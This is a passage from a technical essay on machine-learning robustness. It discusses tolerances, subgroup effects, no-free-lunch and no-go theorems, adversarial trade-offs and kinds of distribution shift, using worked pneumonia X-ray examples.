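The stability score shows the problem, since M gets about 0.3 while O and N both get 1. Only O does well on both stability and quality, so the two scores work together here, but quoting either alone could mislead. A buyer at hospital B would learn more from just the unfamiliar half of the quality score, which excludes the credit for hospital A.

The result also depends on the choice of naive model. Navarro and colleagues considered one that assumes constant velocity, which is easy to understand but so weak that every serious model would look good by comparison. They call the choice of reference an open problem.

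### When performance improves

Suppose the German speech system recognises 96% of men's sentences and 86% of women's. (The draft standard has a similar example, without figures for accuracy.) Its developer tests it on equal numbers of each and gets 91%. Customers then use it with other mixes of speakers, and the tolerance is 2 points:

| Speakers | Accuracy | Change | Two-sided tolerance | One-sided tolerance |
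|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half men, half women | 91% | – | – | – |
| 80% men, 20% women | 94% | +3 | Fails | Passes |
| 20% men, 80% women | 88% | −3 | Fails | Fails |

A two-sided tolerance limits both gains and losses in performance, while a one-sided tolerance limits only losses. Freiesleben and Grote's formula is two-sided if d is an ordinary distance, because a gain of 3 points then counts as the same distance as a loss of 3. The performance-drop test in the ISO draft is one-sided, because a gain is a negative drop and always lies below the threshold.

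Most customers would choose the one-sided version, as few would object to accuracy being higher than claimed. There are still reasons to want the two-sided version. If accuracy suddenly rises at one hospital, the staff may have stopped sending the system difficult X-rays, or the training data may have included some test patients. Someone who uses the 91% for planning, for example to decide how many typists to keep for corrections, also wants to know whether accuracy could be higher or lower than that.

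A one-sided test also gives developers a reason to choose a difficult reference setting. If the speech company had used the mix with 80% women as its reference, the reference score would be 88%, and both other mixes would count as improvements. Rule M is right 20% of the time at hospital C, so with C as the reference it would improve by 30 points at B and 75 at A, and would count as perfectly robust. A claim with a one-sided tolerance therefore has to specify the reference setting and the score there.

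### Averages and groups

The speech system recognises 96% of men's sentences and 86% of women's in all three mixes, and only the number of men and women changes. If the target were the accuracy for each group separately, the drop would be zero and the system would be robust to any mix. Women would still get a worse product than men, but that is a fault in the system's ordinary performance. A comparison of before and after cannot reveal it, for the same reason that it cannot reveal what is wrong with rule N.

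It is more dangerous when a group's results change but the overall average barely moves. Suppose children make up 5% of the patients at both hospital A and a new hospital, and a model is right about 80% of both adults and children at A. At the new hospital it is still right about 80% of adults but only 40% of children. Its overall accuracy there is 78%, a drop of 2 points, so it passes if the tolerance is 5 points.

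If a group makes up a share s of the patients and its accuracy falls by g points, average accuracy falls by only s × g points. With 80% accuracy and a tolerance of a 5-point drop in the average, accuracy for a group of up to 6.25% of patients could fall from 80% to zero without the system failing the test. Lowering the tolerance reduces the size of the group this can happen to but doesn't remove the problem.

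The ISO draft requires testers to evaluate each part of the intended domain against its own threshold. They may divide the data into regions but must justify the division, so that nobody chooses the boundaries to get a better result.

This is a good rule, but it requires a lot of data. A test set of 1,000 patients would contain about 50 children, and the margin of error for 50 patients at 80% accuracy is about 11 points either way. Measuring the children's accuracy to within 5 points takes roughly 250 of them, and detecting a 5-point drop takes more, since the scores from both hospitals are uncertain. With many small groups, some will also appear to fail by chance. The tester also has to think of a group and know who belongs to it. If nobody recorded which patients have pacemakers, the tester can't check whether the model fails on them, whatever the threshold.

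### Handing over to a person

A claim of robustness must specify whether it refers to the accuracy of the model alone or of the whole system, including the people who work with it. For example, when a model fails on an X-ray, the patient may still come to no harm because the software passes the image to a radiologist. This counts as robustness only if the claim covers the whole system.

The ISO draft allows the wider reading. It accepts robustness through "organizational measures", in which case the tester may check whether the system correctly detects the conditions for a hand-over. The ISO/IEC vocabulary of 2022 defines robustness more narrowly and would put graceful failure under resilience. The EU AI Act also supports the wider reading. AESIA quotes a recital under which technical solutions for robustness may include mechanisms for a system to "safely interrupt its operation" outside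 set boundaries.

How well this works depends on what share of the X-rays the detector flags. Suppose a radiologist is right 92% of the time, and software built on rule M refers the X-rays it flags as suspicious at hospital C to her. If it refers every X-ray there, accuracy is 92%, which is 3 points below M's score at hospital A and within the 5-point tolerance. If it refers 90% and M diagnoses the rest with its usual 20% accuracy, overall accuracy falls to about 85%, 10 points below M's score at A. The software would have to refer more than 97% to stay within the tolerance.

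A detector that looks at one image at a time would probably fall far short of that, because no single X-ray from hospital C looks unusual. The difference appears only across many patients. The marker and the opacity indicate different diagnoses in 23% of X-rays at hospital A, compared with 68% at hospital C. Software that tracked this rate could detect the difference within a few dozen patients, without knowing any correct diagnoses, and then refer everyone.

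Software that handed over every X-ray to the radiologist would be 92% accurate at every hospital, well above rule O, but it would save nobody any work. It would be a safer version of rule N. A developer who counts hand-overs as robustness should therefore state how many cases the system hands over in each setting. The hospital also needs a radiologist who is free to take those cases, and one is not always available.

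## Can a system be robust under any circumstances?

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under any circumstances. Software that diagnosed pneumonia by tossing a coin would qualify, because it would be right about half the time at every hospital, regardless of the patients or what the scanner printed on the images. Rule N, which always answers "no pneumonia", would not qualify, because its accuracy depends on how many patients have pneumonia. It would be right 50% of the time where half the patients had it, but only 10% of the time in a ward where 90% did.

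It is less clear whether a system that does better than a coin toss could be robust under all circumstances. Three lines of research suggest that it could not: a theorem about learning, a theorem about small changes to an input, and an apparent trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack. Critics have good reasons to dispute the premises of each.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved what are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone tastes six kinds, dislikes them all, and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible cases: both are tasty, both are bad, only the first is tasty, or only the second is. Any prediction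 is completely right in one case, half right in two and completely wrong in one, so its average score is 50%. Even after six bad bowls, predicting more bad oatmeal is no more accurate, on average, than predicting tasty oatmeal.

If every possible way of labelling the inputs gets equal weight, any learning algorithm that chooses between two answers is right about unseen inputs half the time. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average".

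The equal weighting is the weak point, because it makes each new example a fifty-fifty guess however many examples an algorithm has already processed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that earlier critics described this as a universe in which learning is impossible, and unsurprisingly all algorithms do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert first has to justify the equal weights, which he has not done.

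They are probably right, but a weaker result, which doesn't depend on how situations are weighted, is enough to show that no algorithm that uses only data is robust under all circumstances. For every such algorithm, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, the algorithm trains on at most half of the possible inputs, and there is always a situation in which its expected error is above 25% although another algorithm would make no mistakes.

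In the three-hospital example, the reverse of rule M answers "no pneumonia" whenever M answers "pneumonia", and vice versa. It is right 5% of the time at hospital A, where M is right 95% of the time, but at hospital C it is right 80% of the time and M only 20%. No amount of data from A could show which rule will do better at an untested hospital.

Developers can still have good reasons for their choices, because they know things that are not in their data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, needs initial probabilities before it can give any output. Mathematicians can then prove that the algorithm does well if the assumptions hold. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a similar dependence as a formula, in which performance is the product of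 two vectors, each with an entry for every possible target function. A developer who assumes that pneumonia looks the same everywhere, but that hospitals move their scanners around, has a reason to choose rule O over rule M, though the strength of that reason depends on how well founded the assumptions are.

### Small changes and the no-go theorem

A more modest goal is robustness to any small change in a system's input. Hornischer (2026) argues in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that even this is impossible if the requirement is strict.

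Hornischer's main example is software that reads handwritten digits. The software is locally robust on an image if it gives the same answer, correct or not, for every sufficiently similar image. It is globally robust in recognising 2s if it is locally robust on every realistic image that it classifies as a 2, including images it has never processed.

The simplest version of the theorem makes two assumptions. "Similar" means closer than some fixed distance, say 0.1, and it is possible to turn any realistic image into any other gradually, with only realistic images along the way. The proof is short:

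1. Take a clear 2, which the software classifies as a 2, and a clear 7.
2. Build a chain of realistic images from the 2 to the 7, with each image less than 0.1 from the next.
3. The software answers "2" for the first image. If it is globally robust, it must also answer "2" for everything within 0.1, which includes the second image.
4. The same reasoning takes the answer from the second image to the third, and so on along the chain.
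5. The software therefore answers "2" for the clear 7.

So globally robust software must classify every realistic image as a 2, or none of them.

Hornischer's full theorem drops both assumptions. It concerns "trustworthy" behaviours, such as classifying an image as a 2, and leaves open what exactly makes a behaviour trustworthy or two images similar. It needs only four principles, which all look reasonable:

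- Factivity: if the software shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows it on that input.
- Robustness: whenever the software shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. A clearly written 2, for instance, should be robustly not a 7.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that no small change can trick the software into it.

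Together they rule out any boundary between inputs where the software shows a trustworthy behaviour and similar inputs where it doesn't. To see why, call an image trickable if the software does not classify it as a 2 but does classify some similar image as a 2. If there is a trickable image, then by Moore-closure and Countermodels there must be a robustly trickable one, meaning that it and all similar images are trickable. But the software classifies no trickable image as a 2, so it classifies no image similar to this one as a 2. This image is therefore not trickable, which is a contradiction.

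### Whether realistic images form a chain

The simple proof fails if no chain of realistic images leads from a 2 to a 7, as Hornischer accepts. When "similar" means closer than a fixed distance, the result applies separately to each cluster of images that such chains connect. If all the 2s were in one cluster and all the 7s in another, software could be globally robust and always right.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four well-known image collections. Their distance is the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with the size of the changes that researchers usually allow an attacker:

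| Collection | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two distances exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Any chain of MNIST images from a 2 to a 7 would have to step between two digits with different labels, and that step would be at least 0.737. With steps limited to 0.1, the collection contains no such chain.

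A collection holds only the images that somebody gathered, though, and many people write digits that could be a 1 or a 7. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some dogs may look like cats, but say that standard collections mostly leave such pictures out. Ambiguous pictures can also be generated. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend pairs of classes, such as golden retriever and lion, into 1,008 pictures. Not all looked natural, but people mostly agreed which of the two classes each one showed. Whether such pictures count as realistic depends on the system's intended domain.

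A chain of gradually changing images is more plausible in medicine. Pneumonia develops gradually, so at some point between a healthy lung and a sick one, the correct diagnosis changes even though the image barely does. Perfectly accurate software would have to change its answer there too, so it could not be globally robust.

### Ways around the theorem

One way out is to require the software to have some margin around every input, but let that margin shrink as the input gets closer to the boundary between two answers. This means giving up the Countermodels principle, because images exactly on the boundary are trickable but none of them is robustly trickable.

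It also makes robustness too easy to achieve. Hornischer considers a neural network that answers "stop sign" whenever it calculates a probability above 0.9. If the probability for some image is 0.91, a small enough change to the image will keep it above 0.9, because the outputs of typical networks vary continuously with the input. Every such network is therefore robust in recognising stop signs, however badly its developers trained it. The margin within which the image can change might be smaller than a computer can represent. Requiring a minimum margin would fix that, but then the original theorem applies again.

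Another way to avoid triviality is to require only that most similar inputs get the same answer, for example that an input drawn at random near the original gets it with a probability above 70%. Hornischer calls this a promising middle way and gives a non-trivial example, again without the Countermodels principle. Factivity can also fail, since most neighbours of an input can get an answer that the input itself doesn't.

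The practical drawback of a probabilistic standard is that it disregards rare failures. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain that most neural networks withstand a lot of random noise, yet virtually any image can be deliberately changed by a tiny amount to make the network get it wrong. Such a network could meet a probabilistic standard. That may be acceptable if the concern is noise from a cheap scanner, but not if someone is trying to fool the software.

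A simpler remedy is to let the software output "unclear". The theorem still applies, because somewhere a small change must turn "2" into "unclear". But if the band of unclear images is wide enough, no single small change can turn "2" into "7", which is the mistake most users worry about. The drawback is that a person has to deal with the unclear cases.

### Accuracy against adversarial robustness

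Even if a robust classifier exists, making a model robust might make it less accurate. The usual defence against attackers is adversarial training, in which developers look for the most damaging small change to each training example and train the model on the altered version. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that on some data no classifier can have both very high accuracy on unaltered examples (ordinary accuracy) and high accuracy under attack (robust accuracy).

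In an invented dataset, each label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change that mean to −0.03 times the label. The sign of the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes.

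Let *p* be the reliability of the strong feature and 1 − δ the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against such an attacker

robust accuracy ≤ δ*p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and 99% ordinary accuracy, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%.

This happens because the attack makes misleading examples look like ordinary ones. Without an attacker, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the weak features then usually contradict it. A classifier that is wrong at most 1% of the time can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attack creates identical conflicts in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, so doing so gives the right answer in at most 19% of all cases. Going against both kinds of feature when they agree would lose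 more ordinary accuracy than it could gain under attack.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both ordinary and robust accuracy, so giving up 4 points of ordinary accuracy raises the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points. More data would not remove this trade-off. As with rules M and O, the better predictor is also the one that circumstances can reverse.

Yang and colleagues reply that real images differ from the invented data, where noise makes the two classes overlap and the attacker can make either class look like the other. In the four image collections, the classes are at least three times as far apart as the usual attack can move an image. They prove that if every two classes are at least 2*r* apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that also withstands every change smaller than *r*. It assigns each image to the nearest class. After such a change, an image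 is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier gives the same answer.

This proves that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible image in each class, but developers only have samples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires a huge amount of data.

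Each example in Prach and Lampert's construction has a tiny feature that reveals the label and a set of large features that determine it through an arbitrary rule. An attacker can erase the tiny feature, so a robust classifier has to use the rule. For 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large features with two values each, which gives 65,536 combinations. The training data covers at most 1.5% of them and the classifier has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result averages over all possible rules, and the same objection applies, since real images follow more regular rules. Still, Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 too.

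Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that the problem is learning from limited data. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its training images right but only 83.5% of its test images, while an ordinarily trained network got 93.8% of the test images right. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For one robust training method on the house numbers, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, which could not have happened if there were a strict trade-off between the two.

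Later results show the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues reported an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 79.6% ordinary accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a model with 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy against changes of the same size. Both figures are much higher, but the best ordinary model scores 99.5%. Only two of the 186 robust models Bunzel examined beat an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, each by about 0.4 points.

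*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides errors under attack into ordinary errors and boundary errors, where the model's answer is right but so close to the decision boundary that a small change can flip it. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model makes ordinary errors on 6.4% of examples and boundary errors on 18.3%, so most of its remaining errors under attack are boundary errors.

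Training against stronger attacks does not necessarily help. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it reduced ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness does not seem unavoidable for clean image collections and small changes, but developers who want robust models still have to accept lower accuracy.

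### What "a variety of circumstances" can still demand

These results do not rule out a system that is robust under all circumstances within a limited range. Rule O is 80% accurate at any hospital where the opacity agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. This holds for any share of ill patients and any scanner, including future ones. The only assumption is how often lung opacity agrees with the diagnosis, which a hospital can check on its own patients before it buys the software.

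A standard that uses the phrase "a variety of circumstances" could therefore require developers to state which conditions must stay the same and to maintain performance when anything else changes. Freiesleben and Grote observe that hardly any system is stable under every possible change, so this requirement is probably the strongest a standard can set, though it is still much stronger than requiring a list of hospitals where the software has worked.

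A standard for robustness to small input changes could require a fixed margin wherever the correct answer is clear, for example on X-rays that several radiologists diagnose the same way. Borderline images would need a looser rule or have to be referred to a doctor, and developers would have to report how many images are borderline.

A standard would also have to list different kinds of change separately, because robustness to one may not carry over to another. Reznik and colleagues tested four models that withstand small pixel changes well by the standards of their field. On blended pictures that set two of these models against each other, each model matched people's choices only about half the time. The two models in each pair gave opposite answers, so exactly one had to match and the average had to be about half. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the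 pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

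## Distribution shift: the ways in which circumstances change

Machine learning researchers classify changes in circumstances by their effect on the data, because nobody writing a standard can list every future scanner, flu season and patient that a system must handle. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model's training data came from and the one its later inputs come from.

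Let X be the input and Y the correct answer. There are two ways to break down how often each combination occurs:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y∣X) = P(Y) × P(X∣Y)

For the X-ray software, P(X) describes how common each kind of image is, and P(Y∣X) is the chance that a patient with a given image has pneumonia. P(Y) is the share of patients who have pneumonia, and P(X∣Y) describes what the images of patients with and without pneumonia look like.

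The first four rows below follow Zhao's (2026) classification in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The last two describe how a shift comes about, so they can overlap with the others. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | A road-sign reader moves to a snowy country with the same signs |
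| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but sick lungs look the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y∣X) | Nothing in particular | People with the same job and education earn more in one state than in another |
| Subpopulation shift | The share of each group | The pattern within each group | More of a speech system's users are women |
| Performative shift | Whatever the model's predictions influence | Whatever they don't influence | Doctors treat the patients a model flags, and fewer fall ill |
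| Adversarial change | The inputs, in the way that hurts the model most | The correct answers and a limit on the size of the change | Someone alters a few pixels so that the software misses a case |

Zhao warns that people often name a type of shift without checking whether the part it assumes is fixed stays fixed. Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient coughs, and that 90% of people with pneumonia cough but only 10% of others do. If these rates hold while pneumonia spreads from 1% of patients to 10%, the chance that a coughing patient has it rises from 8% to 50%. A developer who mistook this label shift for covariate shift would assume the chance was still 8%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) make the same point with the cough example, though without these figures, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

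The more plausible assumption depends partly on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so we can reasonably expect the symptoms of pneumonia to stay the same when the disease becomes more common. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, but it could change the opinion of a doctor who judges the mole from the photograph. So the same X-rays may require different assumptions depending on whether the labels came from a laboratory or a radiologist.

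### When a disease becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest kind of distribution shift to calculate. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases (its recall, which doctors call sensitivity) and clears 90% of patients who don't have pneumonia (its specificity). The developer tests it on a group in which half the patients have pneumonia, then sells it to a clinic where 5% do.

Neither figure changes under label shift. As Lipton and colleagues prove, the model's output depends on the disease only through the image, so if sick patients' images look the same as before, the model will flag the same share of them. Other measures do change:

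| Measure | 50% have pneumonia | 5% have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are correct (precision) | 90% | 32% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 90% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no pneumonia" | 50% | 95% |

Out of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 50 are ill and the model flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who are healthy, so only 45 of the 140 patients it flags are ill.

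With a tolerance of 5 points, the model passes on accuracy but fails on precision, as rule O did at a clinic with fewer pneumonia patients. However, for a doctor who uses the software to rule out pneumonia, it works better than the test results indicated.

Even the constant accuracy is a coincidence, because

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. Accuracy stays the same only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. A model with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would also be 90% accurate in the first setting, but 85.5% accurate at the clinic.

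Real differences in prevalence can be larger than this. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. A model that called every mass in the iCAD data malignant would be right 99.6% of the time, and two benign cases are too few to estimate specificity well. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older, so label shift alone would be a poor description of the change between datasets.

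### Shifts that respond to the model

A model's own predictions can change the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment. The shift can make a prediction come true or make it false.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of heart disease without treatment. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients fall ill instead of 40. The prediction now looks much too high. If the developer retrains the model on these results, the new model will predict 20%, the doctors will stop treating, and 40 patients will fall ill. No single prediction can be right for this group, since anything above 30% leads to a rate of 20% and anything else leads to 40%.

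*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting accurate predictions from wanting a particular outcome. The hospital should prefer the inaccurate prediction of 40%, because it saves 20 people from heart disease. A robustness test that compared predictions with outcomes would count that prediction as a failure.

This example is also a concept shift, because the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the outcome changes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that in such cases a prediction can change whether a person becomes ill but not their age or smoking history.

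*Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats adversarial attacks as a special case of performative prediction. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, also class them as a kind of distribution shift. They differ from other shifts because the attacker picks the worst available change for each input. Rule M, which follows the scanner's marker, is right 20% of the time at hospital C. An attacker who could print or erase the marker on every image would reduce its accuracy to zero.

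If a model still gets 60% of a set of images right after the most damaging attack within some limit, it will get at least 60% of them right after any other change within that limit, including random noise. This guarantee doesn't cover using the model at another hospital, where the images are of different patients rather than altered versions of the original set.

### Classifying the move from hospital A to hospital C

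The move from hospital A to hospital C is concept shift because P(Y∣X) changes. A patient whose X-ray has a marker but no lung opacity has an 83% chance of pneumonia at A and a 6% chance at C. P(X) changes too, because one sign appears without the other much more often at C, but in covariate shift P(Y∣X) would stay the same. The move isn't label shift either, because half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, so P(Y) doesn't change.

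Pneumonia itself is no different at C, so the move there is a concept shift only for a model that receives the whole image and nothing else. If the developer cropped the margins so that only the lungs remained, there would be no shift. If the developer instead added the hospital's name as an input, P(Y∣X) would stay fixed, because the chance of pneumonia given the image and the hospital is the same in training and deployment. The move would then be a covariate shift to an input, "hospital C", that the training data never contained, but this description is no more helpful to a developer who has data only from A.

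Subpopulation shift is probably the most useful description of the change from A to C. The patients form two groups, those whose marker agrees with their diagnosis and those whose marker is misleading. Within each group, A and C have identical patterns of images and diagnoses. Only the groups' shares differ, with the first group making up 95% of patients in A and 20% in C. Rule M is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, while rule O, which follows the opacity, is 80% accurate in both.

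Overall accuracy is an average over the groups, so it cannot fall below the accuracy in the worst group. Rule O will therefore be at least 80% accurate on any mix of these two groups, while rule M's accuracy could fall to 0%. A developer who suspected the marker could have discovered this at hospital A by checking the 50 or so test patients whose marker is misleading.

### A limit on the error in a new setting

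Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do after a shift. It covers every rule in a set of candidates. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

Take rule M's move from A to C, with O and M as the only candidates:

- The error in the old setting is 0.05, because M is wrong for 5% of patients at A.
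- The divergence, d, measures how differently the candidates disagree in the two settings. For each pair of rules, find how often they give different answers in each setting. Then d is twice the largest difference. O and M disagree 23% of the time at A and 68% at C, so d is 0.90 and half of it is 0.45.
- The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one candidate has across the two settings. O has 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 and M has 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85, so λ is 0.40.

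The limit is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.90, and M's true error at C is 0.80. The proof takes a few short steps:

1. Whenever M is wrong at C, either O is also wrong or the two rules disagree. M's error is therefore at most O's error plus the rate of disagreement, which is 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88.
2. The rate of disagreement at C is at most the rate at A plus half the divergence.
3. The rules can disagree at A only if one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most 0.05 + 0.20.
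4. Substituting gives 0.20 + (0.05 + 0.20) + 0.45 = 0.90. The two errors of 0.20 belong to rule O and add up to λ.

The limit is close to M's true error, but it doesn't help in choosing a rule. For O it is 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.05, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. O's true error is only 0.20. Since d and λ are the same for every candidate, ranking candidates by the limit is the same as ranking them by their error in the old setting, which would lead to choosing M.

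Estimating each term also takes different data. The first needs labelled X-rays from A, which the developer has. The divergence needs only unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals, because checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. But λ needs diagnoses from C. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case for adapting a model to a new setting. A developer who assumed λ was close to zero here would expect an error of at most about 50%, but the actual error is 80%.

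The allowance for sampling error can also be large. With 10,000 unlabelled X-rays from each hospital and 95% confidence, the general formula adds about 0.19, which raises the limit for M above 1. When there are only two rules, counting the disagreements directly would give a far more precise result.

Some developers try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent its inputs without revealing which setting they came from. Zhao notes that this can increase λ. The marker and the opacity each appear on half the X-rays at both A and C, so a representation that kept only one of them would reveal nothing about which hospital an X-ray came from. Training on A's diagnoses would favour the marker, because it predicts them better than the opacity does. The divergence would fall to zero, but λ would rise to 0.85 and M would be wrong at C as often as before.

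### Why adaptation needs assumptions

The difficulty with λ extends beyond one proof. Lipton and colleagues state that adapting a model to unlabelled data from a new setting is impossible without assumptions about how the distribution changes.

The simplest case is an input that never occurs in training. Suppose hospital A treats no children, and children make up 20% of the patients at a new hospital. Imagine two versions of the new hospital in which the children have the same X-rays but opposite diagnoses. The training data and the unlabelled X-rays are the same in both versions, so any learning method will produce the same model for both. In at least one version, that model will be wrong for at least half the children, or at least 10% of all patients. Zhao gives a general proof along these lines for methods that use only data from the old setting.

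The problem remains even if every kind of X-ray occurs in training. A hypothetical twin of hospital C could have identical images but with every diagnosis reversed. Rule M would be right 80% of the time at the twin and rule O 20%, the reverse of their accuracies at C. A developer could not tell which of the two hospitals the X-rays came from, even with an unlimited number of them, if they were unlabelled. The first two terms of the limit are also the same for both hospitals, but λ is 0.40 at C and 0.25 at its twin.

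A doctor would dismiss the twin immediately, because most people with pneumonia there would have clear lungs. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, knowledge from outside the data can justify assuming that something specific stays fixed, which makes adaptation possible. Zhao also describes a recent approach in which a learning method must either produce a model with low error or reject the new data as too different.

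### Which shifts dominate in tables of data

Research on distribution shift has concentrated on images, where covariate shift is a natural assumption. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead studied data in tables, such as census records of people's age, job and education. They trained more than 86,000 model versions on five datasets and tested them mostly on data from places not used in training.

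To find out what caused a loss of accuracy, they used a method that compares the two places on inputs common to both. If a model still does worse when the mix of people is the same, the relation between inputs and answers must have changed. They report these results for the best version of a standard model:

| Data and move | Accuracy drop (points) | Share of the drop due to P(Y∣X) |
|---|---|---|
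| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift artificially to have an example caused by changes in the inputs. In most of the 169 moves where performance dropped by more than 8 points, the main cause was a change in P(Y∣X). The paper gives the share as 80% in its introduction and 87% in a later section. Because these moves all had large drops and were mostly between places, the figures don't show how common concept shift is in tabular data generally.

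The relationship between inputs and labels probably changes more often in tables than in images because tables leave out relevant information. A person's income depends on the local economy, for example, but the census table used to predict it has no column for that. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, so the label rarely depends on where someone took the picture. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation.

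Medical images probably fall in between. They are pictures, but a laboratory diagnosis depends on more than the pixels show. The marker at hospital A is informative only because of a fact about the wards that isn't in the image.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only the inputs change, a single model could in principle be the best possible one everywhere. If P(Y∣X) changes, Liu and colleagues note, doing well in one place may require doing worse in another. Among rules that use the two signs, no rule does better than M at hospital A or better than O at hospital C. The remedies in this case are to collect the missing variable or to gather labelled data from the new place. For the move to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that the relation had changed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs, so it would be sensible to start data collection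 with them.

### Mild and severe shifts

A shift also has a degree, and success at one degree need not extend to the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced levels. They trained models on clean images and the mildest noise, then chose the models that did best at level 4. The table gives their accuracy at that level and the next two:

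| Training method and network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Standard, large network | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| CAD, small network | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

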